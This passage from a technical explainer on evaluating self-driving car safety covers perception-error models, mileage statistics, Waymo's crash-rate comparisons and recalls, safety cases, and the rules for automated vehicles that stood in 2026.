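A PEM can also help engineers design a system. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, analyse a car-following controller mathematically. The vehicle ahead switches at random between detected (state 1) and missed (state 0), and the measurements contain noise. The controller passes their test if there are positive definite matrices *P*₀ and *P*₁ such that, for both states *i*,

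$$A_i^{\top} P_i + P_i A_i + \sum_j q_{ij} P_j < 0$$

where *A*ᵢ describes how errors in gap and speed change under the controller, *q*ᵢⱼ is the rate of switching from state *i* to a different state *j*, and *q*ᵢᵢ is minus the total rate of leaving state *i*. Passing means that the average squared error stays bounded, because corrections made while the car detects the vehicle outweigh the drift while it doesn't. This does not rule out a collision, since a bounded average still allows occasional large errors.

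In the milder tests, detection lasted two seconds on average and a miss lasted a quarter of a second, so the car missed the vehicle ahead 11% of the time. By the same reasoning as before, the probability of missing it throughout a given second was 0.11*e*⁻⁴, or about one in 490. In a harsher test, the car missed the vehicle 43% of the time. The controller designed with the miss rates in mind kept a stable gap, but three others, including the Intelligent Driver Model, did not, and there were collisions at around 4 and 7 seconds.

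The successful controller was given the miss rates in advance, could detect when it had lost the vehicle, and still received a noisy estimate of relative speed during a miss. A car has none of this information about a pedestrian it has never detected. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that real miss rates may vary with weather, traffic and light. Their companion paper, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), extends the analysis to include a bounded bias in the measurements.

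Engineers can also train the perception network to avoid the most harmful errors. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculated a risk *ρ*(*s*, *ε*), the future cost of making error *ε* in situation *s*, and added it to the usual training loss *L*:

$$L_R = L + \lambda\,\rho(s, \varepsilon)$$

The constant *λ* sets how much the risk counts. An example from Corso, Katz and colleagues is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. If the network overestimates the tilt, the motor still pushes the right way, but if it detects no tilt, the motor does nothing. The new loss penalises the second error more. The researchers also collected extra training data in situations where errors would do the most harm. Their methods cut the collision risk of a camera-based aircraft avoidance system by up to 37%, but were not tested on cars.

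### Correcting perception on the road

A perception contract sets limits on perception errors instead of giving their probabilities. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it as a set *M*(*x*) of allowed readings for each true situation *x*. The set must contain every reading the network can produce in that situation (conformance), and the controller must keep the car safe for every reading in the set (correctness).

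A moving car knows the reading but not the true situation, so Miao and colleagues reverse the contract:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}$$

The controller acts on the most dangerous situation that could have produced reading *y*. If a reading of 30 metres in fog could come from a true gap of 22 to 33 metres, the car drives as if the gap were 22 metres.

Miao and colleagues tested this on a cruise-control and lane-keeping system in 54 CARLA scenarios, which combined three roads, three steering controllers and six kinds of weather. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real networks, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain but in none of the other nine. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%) and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average. They chose extreme bad weather, so 45 out of 54 is not an estimate of how often such a system fails.

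Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to situations in which the true state lay outside the set. They had learned the reversed contract from about 5,000 examples, and on test data the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Their safety proof requires the set always to contain it. The results also depended heavily on the steering controller. With the same perception networks and weather, the correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 with another and six with the third. The researchers had fine-tuned both networks on CARLA images, so the test did not include the errors those networks would make with real cameras.

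## Checking the estimates against crashes on the road

The accuracy of a simulated collision rate depends on how realistic the simulation's traffic, sensors and perception errors are. Comparing the rate with crashes on real roads checks all of these at once, and also captures the effect of mistakes nobody thought to model. But serious crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before it can give a reliable estimate of their rate.

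### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet drives *N* miles without a certain kind of crash. If the true rate is *λ* per mile and crashes happen independently, the probability of such a clean record is *e*^(−*λN*). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

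If a fleet drives *N* miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is 3/*N* per mile, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that a crash happens less than once in 100 million miles, the fleet needs to drive 300 million miles without one. If one crash does occur, the 3 becomes 4.74 and the fleet needs 474 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even a fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have a 45% chance of failing this test by having at least one death.

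Measuring the rate takes much longer than putting a ceiling on it. To estimate a rate *λ* to within a fraction *δ*, with 95% confidence, the fleet needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96/\delta)^2}{\lambda}$$

miles. For a precision of 20% at the human death rate, that means 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before release, that the cars were safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries. They did allow that a few million miles could demonstrate an acceptable injury rate if the cars drove them perfectly.

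When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo (2026) reported that month that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take about 42 years. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't list deaths separately. It drove nearly all these miles after opening to the public, so they don't contradict Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release.

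The miles also come from many versions of the software. A version that stays in service for ten weeks collects about 40 million miles, and a clean record over that distance shows only that the rate is below 7.5 per 100 million miles. Combining the versions gives a tighter bound, but only on their average rate.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes nobody knows anything about the car except its mileage. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes a later version that calculates how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose a car's fatal-crash rate is either one in 100 million miles or one in 10 million, and it then drives 30 million miles without a fatal crash. An engineer who began 90% sure of the lower rate ends up 99% sure, while one who began 10% sure ends up 62% sure. Evidence from before the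 driving therefore still matters, because the same record can satisfy one engineer but not the other.

### Building a fair human benchmark

Self-driving cars have had enough injury crashes to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. Both rates are usually given in incidents per million miles (IPMM), and most of the effort goes into making sure they measure the same thing.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers first requires crash rates from similar roads. Waymo's analysis uses police-reported crashes and miles driven from state records for the counties where it operates, and includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. The resulting human rate for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rates are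 much closer, at 0.56 and 0.67. Its reduction relative to human drivers therefore looks larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) mainly because the human benchmark is much higher there, and an error in that benchmark would directly affect the result.

Crash rates also need to be compared in the same units. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet operator counts its own vehicles that crash, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. A fleet that crashed as often as other vehicles would look nearly twice as dangerous if its rate were compared with 1.9.

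The crash definitions also have to match, so the analysis excludes scrapes and compares crashes that caused injuries or deployed airbags. Waymo also raises its any-injury benchmark to account for the 32% of injury crashes that human drivers don't report. If it does this by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the human rate rises by 47%, and without the correction the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The true reduction could be larger or smaller than 82%, because the 32% is a national estimate and reporting varies between places. Waymo has no estimate of underreporting for airbag and serious-injury crashes, so it doesn't correct those benchmarks, and they are probably a little low.

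Crash rates are higher late at night, but the analysis can't match Waymo and human driving by time of day because the available counts of human mileage are annual averages. The benchmark also covers everybody on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars, so it can be used to compare Waymo with existing traffic but not with a sober, attentive person in a new car.

Finally, the tester needs an interval that works for small counts. For *k* observed crashes, the exact 95% Poisson interval runs from *μ*_L to *μ*_U, where

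$$P(X \ge k \mid \mu_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid \mu_U) = 0.025$$

and *X* is a Poisson count with the given average. The lower limit is the smallest average that could plausibly have produced so many crashes, and the upper limit is the largest that could plausibly have produced so few.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer with any reported injury.

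The serious-injury figure rests on very few crashes. Waymo gives the reduction as 94.82%, or 55 crashes. If *E* is the number expected from human drivers and *O* the number observed, then

$$E - O = 55, \qquad \frac{O}{E} = 0.0518 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E \approx 58,\; O \approx 3$$

The rates for individual cities also imply three such crashes, with one in Phoenix, two in the San Francisco area and none elsewhere. For three crashes, the Poisson interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing these limits by 58 gives a reduction of 85% to 99%. The table gives results for the other outcomes using the same method, which treats the human benchmark as exact.

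| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Front-to-rear, any injury | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Front-to-rear, airbag fired | 57 | 34 | 41% | 17% to 59% |

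These intervals account only for random variation in the number of crashes. Without the reporting correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes is 74%, which lies outside the interval of 79% to 85%, so the choice of benchmark affects this estimate more than random variation does.

The count of three could also rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and marks a case as unknown until the report arrives. But even if three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%.

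Waymo's previous update, which covered just over 220 million miles, also implies three serious crashes, compared with 50 expected. So its cars apparently had no serious crashes in the next 50 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about eight. Late police reports could still change that count.

City results need more careful interpretation. The reduction in serious-injury crashes is 100% in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes, so zero is strong evidence that the fleet is safer. In Atlanta, they would have had about two, so even a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

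### Rear-end crashes and freeways

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only about half, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in front-to-rear crashes would be only about 23%.

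The front-to-rear totals don't show what to fix, because they don't separate crashes in which another car hit the Waymo from those in which the Waymo hit another car. Even a careful driver might have been unable to prevent most of the crashes in which the Waymo was hit, or the Waymo might be braking in ways that surprise the drivers behind it. A tester could look at how hard and how suddenly the Waymo braked before each of these crashes.

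The evidence on head-on crashes is also weak. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, and the difference is not statistically significant. More data would be especially useful here because closing speeds in head-on crashes are high.

Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, although it began carrying passengers there in 2025. Serious crashes may be rarer per mile on freeways but happen at higher speeds, so neither the human benchmark nor Waymo's advantage applies there.

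### Peer review, insurance claims and criticism

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmarks at all three levels of severity, and no significant increase in any of 11 crash types. Their rate of injury crashes at intersections was 96% lower, with an interval from 87% to 99%. The reduction is still 96% now that the fleet has driven nearly five times as far, so the early result is unlikely to have been luck.

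Peer reviewers checked the method, but the study is Waymo's own research. Outsiders can repeat much of the work because federal rules require the crash reports it uses, and Waymo publishes its mileage and case lists. Analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. These checks use the same crash reports, so they would not reveal a crash missing from those reports.

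Insurance claims are a separate source of data. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, first compared claims over 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. By the rule of three, having no injury claims over that distance is consistent with a rate of up to 0.8 per million miles. The later study, at 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims, along with the fall in injury claims described earlier. The reductions were almost as large against human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, at 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

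Critics also object that robotaxis drive some of their miles empty, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car. Airbag crashes, which don't depend on who is aboard, also fell by about as much as injury crashes, so the empty miles can't explain most of the difference.

Waymo's reply on extra traffic is less convincing. If robotaxis lead to more driving, they could cause more crashes in total even at a lower rate per mile. Waymo answers that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% for this to happen, but the total depends on how many human-driven miles its cars replace. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human driving they replace. Total injury crashes therefore fall only if at least 18% of Waymo's miles, including those driven empty, replace human driving. The share is probably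 well above that for a taxi service, but it can't be measured from crash data.

### Operators with less data

Zoox and Tesla also claim that their technology is safer than human drivers, the Los Angeles Times reports. Nobody can settle those claims from the federal crash files alone, because calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. Kusano and colleagues took Waymo's crashes from the federal files but its mileage from a public website. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, says in a comment on Waymo's data page that he hopes other companies will publish the same information.

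When a crash report lists the severity of an injury as unknown, Waymo uses the written description of the crash to decide whether anyone was hurt. If a company withheld its descriptions, outsiders could not classify those crashes or tell whether a robotaxi was parked or had pulled out in front of somebody.

A small fleet can't show much about its injury crash rate, even with full reporting. After a million miles without an injury crash, the upper bound on the rate is 3 per million miles, only slightly below the human rate of 3.77 in the areas where Waymo drives. After 100,000 miles, the bound is 30 per million, eight times the human rate. Early investigations of new services therefore have to rely on how the cars behave. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, one day after the launch in Austin.

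### Illegal passes of school buses

Waymo's school bus fault shows that a serious fault can leave the crash rate unchanged. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, a car waiting behind a stopped school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

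Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, recorded the first known case on 22 September, and finished installing a fix on 17 November. It linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. Its cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, or roughly 18 million miles over those nine weeks. A fault that doubled their rate of serious-injury crashes would have added only about 0.2 such crashes in that time, too few to detect from the crash rate.

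The lack of collisions is also weak reassurance. School officials in Austin and Atlanta had counted 26 illegal passes by early December 2025, and Waymo said nobody had been hurt. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with an injury risk of up to about 11% per pass.

The fix did not end the violations. The Austin school district counted a 20th by 1 December, after the update, and Waymo refused the district's request to stop driving while pupils were boarding and leaving buses, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The pass on 12 January 2026 happened after a remote assistant gave the wrong answer, which was a different cause from the one in the recall. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added another pass,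 on 25 March, to its investigation. Koopman, an independent critic of the industry, concluded in the newsletter *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

NHTSA opened its query into the recall on 6 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Reuters reports that Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. Even leaving out the summer holiday, when few school buses run, Austin alone would have issued more than 20 citations since March at its autumn 2025 rate. The absence of citations is therefore good evidence of improvement, provided that the districts still look for violations in the same way.

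### A child in Santa Monica

The collision with a child in Santa Monica appears in the crash statistics as one injury. It should be one of Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes, a total 93% lower than the 93 expected from human drivers.

That reduction can't settle what NHTSA is investigating. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the investigation, covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, as well as speed limits and what the car did after the impact. The overall pedestrian rate combines that street with thousands of quiet ones, so a car could do very well on average and still drive too fast past schools. Testing for this would require a separate benchmark for school zones at drop-off time, and the human mileage data needed to build one are probably missing.

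### Closed road works

Waymo's cars have also driven into freeway construction zones, and the company describes 13 cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car passed ramp-closure signs on 11 April 2026 and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and freeway trips resumed on 25 June with new software.

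On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended its freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company says the Route 101 cases involved no injuries or collisions.

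The published comparison excludes these events because it leaves out freeways and counts only crashes. The events also cast doubt on the Poisson intervals, which assume that crashes happen independently. The 13 cases in the recall fell on just three days, because cars with the same software make the same mistake at the same closure. If one such night ended in several serious crashes, Waymo's total of three could double or triple, which the interval doesn't allow for.

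There may be many less visible cases. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that a CNN analysis in June 2026 found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis had allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights or coming within inches of pedestrians. Waymo called them largely isolated and said that the overwhelming majority of rides are uneventful. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week can have hundreds of such incidents even if almost all its rides are uneventful. To compare robotaxis with human drivers, researchers would need to know how often people do the same things, which police records rarely show.

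### Comparing predictions with results

A direct check on a simulation would compare the crash rate it predicted before launch with the rate on the road afterwards. No company seems to have published such a comparison for a driverless fleet. The OpenPilot estimate described earlier came close to being one, but human supervisors may have prevented the crashes that the simulation predicted.

Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, near Phoenix, and simulated the company's system in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

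The road data are compatible with this but hardly test it, because nearly any large reduction would fit them. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars had one crash with a serious injury or death, against about 9.5 expected. That is a 90% reduction, with an interval from 41% to more than 99%. A reconstruction also contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't predict new kinds of crash that the system itself might cause, for example by driving between cones into a closed lane.

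A better test would record the prediction before the driving starts. Suppose a simulation predicts 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on certain streets. If the cars then drive 20 million miles there, the tester should expect ten injury crashes. Twelve would be unremarkable, but 18 or more would happen only 1.4% of the time if the prediction were right, so a count that high should lead the tester to look for what the simulation left out. The prediction and the crash count must cover the same roads and software, and use the same definition of a crash.

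The braking simulation gave one kind of crash a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. A single such crash would refute an estimate this low, but no fleet could ever drive far enough to confirm it. Testers can instead compare the simulation with road data on everyday events, such as how often the car brakes hard, how close it comes to other road users, and how long its detector misses them. If a simulation predicts 40 hard-braking events per thousand miles and the cars record 80, a few days of driving are enough to show that something in the simulation is wrong.

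## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

A simulation gives the probability of a collision per encounter, but regulators and passengers judge a car by its collisions per mile. The tester therefore has to combine the results from separate scenarios into one rate per mile, justify that rate, and compare it with a chosen limit.

### Adding up the scenarios

The rate of collisions per mile, *λ*, and their expected cost per mile, *C*, are

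$$\lambda = \sum_i f_i\,p_i, \qquad C = \sum_i f_i\,p_i\,h_i$$

where *f*ᵢ is how often per mile the car meets scenario *i*, *p*ᵢ the probability that such an encounter ends in a collision, and *h*ᵢ the average harm of that collision in money.

Suppose other vehicles cut in front of the car twice per 1,000 miles, and the simulated collision probability is 0.00002 per cut-in. Multiplying 0.002 cut-ins per mile by 0.00002 gives 4 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per mile, or 4 per 100 million miles. At an assumed $300,000 per collision, cut-ins cost 1.2 cents a mile. The tester repeats this for every other kind of scenario and adds the results, assigning each encounter to only one kind so that a cut-in during rain in a work zone isn't counted three times.

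How often other drivers cut in depends partly on how the self-driving car behaves. Leaving long gaps, as a cautious car does, leads to more cut-ins, so a frequency taken from recordings of human drivers may be too low.

Each factor also has its own uncertainty. If the tester knows the frequency to within a factor of 1.5 and the collision probability to within a factor of 3, both with 95% confidence, the two are unlikely to be at their worst together. For independent errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is

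$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 1.5)^2 + (\ln 3)^2} \approx 3.2$$

so the rate lies between about 1.2 and 13 per 100 million miles. Adding a factor of 2 for the harm gives a cost between 0.3 and 4.7 cents a mile. Measuring the frequency perfectly would only narrow the rate's factor from 3.2 to 3, so further work should go into the collision probability.

Errors that several scenarios share affect the total more than independent errors of the same size. If 25 scenarios contribute equally to the total and each has an independent error of 50%, the total has an error of only 10%. But if all 25 collision probabilities come from the same faulty perception error model, they are wrong in the same direction and the total is also off by 50%.

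Leaving a scenario off the list amounts to setting its collision rate at zero. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how often the car will meet a kind of encounter that isn't on the list. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters so far. If 10,000 logged encounters include 20 kinds seen only once, about 0.2% of future encounters will be of a new kind. At one encounter per mile, the car would meet an unlisted kind about once every 500 miles, as often as it meets a cut-in.

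These encounters would add another 4 collisions per 100 million miles if the car handled them as well as it handles cut-ins, but 200 if it crashed in one in 1,000 of them. Testers can't measure the crash probability in simulation, because nobody has described the scenarios to simulate. The estimate of added collisions also depends on how finely the tester sorts encounters into kinds, so it is more useful as a warning that the total may be too low than as a number to add to it.

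### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim might be that cut-ins cause fewer than 10 collisions per 100 million miles on certain streets. Narrower claims support it, covering how often cut-ins happen, how likely they are to cause a collision in simulation, and how accurate the simulator is. Each has its own evidence, such as driving logs or track tests. The case also includes the argument's assumptions, for instance that local drivers leave gaps like the recorded ones and that the detector rarely loses a vehicle for more than half a second.

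Testers who state their assumptions can check them after release. Over 100,000 miles, the tester expects 200 cut-ins. If the cars record 300, the count is about seven standard deviations above what was expected, and the assumed frequency is wrong. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers 100,000 miles in about four hours.

The European Commission presented research on such indicators to a UN working group in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises regulatory papers. The research used a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. As in the earlier near-miss studies, the drivers were human, so the results may not carry over to automated cars.

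The company that wants to release the car usually writes the safety case, and it has an incentive to look for supporting evidence. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who looks for evidence against each claim and is free to reject the case.

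### Standards for learned components

Three industry standards describe the evidence such a case should contain. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a detector that misses a dark car at night, while ISO 26262, described earlier, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. They choose an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harm, and use it to work out how much testing they need. The standard suggests ways to choose the criterion but doesn't set the rate.

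UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists many topics that a safety case must cover and requires independent assessment, but sets no pass mark or required test mileage. Koopman, the critic of Waymo's recall mentioned earlier, led the original drafting. For learned components, the topics include the quality and coverage of the training data, the independence of the test data, robustness, and what happens after retraining.

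ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage the datasets through a separate life cycle, analyse the causes of errors, and keep monitoring the component in use. For a pedestrian detector, good evidence under this specification would show that the test data include enough half-hidden people at dusk and no near-copies of training images. It would also show how long the detector's misses last.

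This kind of evidence is harder to assemble for an end-to-end model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that UN regulators consider specific requirements for such models, because it is difficult to see how the models reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or trace the cause of an accident. China invited comments until 10 December 2026 on draft guidance for testing these models, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide.

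### Four rules for accepting a system

The simplest rule is that the car must be safer than the average human driver. A fleet operator can check this against ordinary crash records, but the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from the UK Department for Transport, therefore proposes the standard of a "careful and competent" driver. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents favoured that standard and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a stricter standard, while others doubted that automated cars could meet the proposed one.

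No crash database identifies which drivers were careful and competent. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance on the UN rules that allows manufacturers to use a reference driver, a set of behaviours, or both. Neither method is presumed better. The tester compares the car with a simulated attentive human, as Waymo does, when using a reference driver, and checks whether the car does what a careful driver would do, such as slowing near a school, when using a set of behaviours.

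Another rule forbids any increase in risk for a particular group, such as pedestrians. The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland also discussed the distribution of risk when they considered the standard in a joint report. The fourth rule sets a fixed rate, regardless of how human drivers perform.

These rules can give conflicting results. In a hypothetical city, system A has 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, including 0.4 that involve pedestrians. System B has 2.5, including 0.2 that involve pedestrians.

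| Rule | Limit per million miles | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human driver | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| Careful and competent driver | 2 | Pass | Fail |
| No extra risk to pedestrians | 0.3 | Fail | Pass |
| Fixed rate | 3 | Pass | Pass |

A fixed rate has its own problem, because human crash rates differ between cities. On the human benchmarks given earlier, if the limit were 3 injury crashes per million miles, a car in Phoenix could pass with 54% more injury crashes than human drivers there. A car in San Francisco with 4 per million miles would fail, despite having 40% fewer than human drivers there.

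Comparing self-driving cars with an average driver and with a careful driver can give different results, as Waymo's school bus fault showed. The fleet had far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver, but its cars passed school buses with their stop arms out, which a careful driver doesn't do. They therefore met the average-driver standard but failed the careful-driver standard when it was applied to behaviour.

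Any numerical rule must also specify how to treat uncertainty. If the limit is 10 collisions per 100 million miles, the cut-in estimate of 4 passes, but the upper end of its range, 13, does not. Requiring the upper end to pass puts the burden of proof on the company and rewards it for collecting more evidence.

### The law in December 2026

None of the main sets of rules appears to make approval depend on a particular collision probability. The EU's comes closest.

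| Rules | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Entry into force expected in January 2027 | Safety case; at least as safe as a competent and careful driver |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Documents and tests showing no unreasonable risk |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Enacted, with safety principles published in draft | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers |
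| China's GB 44721-2026 | Applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 | Life-cycle safety process, safety case and tests |
| United States | No dedicated federal safety rule | General vehicle standards, crash reports and recalls |

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted identical requirements for self-driving cars under two treaties (AFP, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Regulation No. 185 is for countries in the 1958 agreement, which recognise each other's approvals. Under the United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July, it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the US and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template that each country may choose to adopt.

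The new UN rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, show that their virtual tests are credible, and monitor the cars after release, according to UN News (2026). Japan's representative said the rules rely more on these processes and the safety case than on pass/fail tests, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The older UN rule for automated lane keeping instead fixes a minimum following distance for each speed, such as 26.7 metres at 60 km/h, according to the copy on Lexploria. Manufacturers can offer a collision probability as evidence under the new rules, but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules prescribe no single performance metric.

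**The EU.** *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs approval of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its life. In the original 2022 text, manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, and a note gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure but allows other measures.

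At an average of 25 mph, a limit of one death per 10 million hours equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for American drivers in 2013. At 60 mph it equals 0.17, so an hourly limit is stricter per mile for faster cars. By the rule of three, confirming on the road with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph.

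Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall through their use. In its draft, the Department for Transport rejects a higher standard because nobody has defined one and it would go beyond the UN rules, which could delay the safety benefits. The Act also requires an annual assessment of how automated vehicles perform, but sets no numerical crash rate.

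GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory standard for systems that drive themselves in set conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, and covers all vehicle types from July 2028. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) lists simulation, field and road tests among the manufacturer's duties. IGARR's *China* (2026), a notice that predates the final standard, adds an assessment of the safety case. Neither source describes a required collision probability.

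Inside Global Tech found no US federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. In October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA was still preparing voluntary guidance that might include chapters on safety cases and testing, and was accepting comments until July 2027. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the UN template would still have to go through US rule-making. States regulate how vehicles operate, which is how California could bar Waymo from its freeways.

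The UN rules will change too. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group expects to finish drafting amendments by January 2029, and its agenda for December 2026 includes end-to-end systems and how to assess a careful and competent driver.

### After an update, a new city or a new sensor

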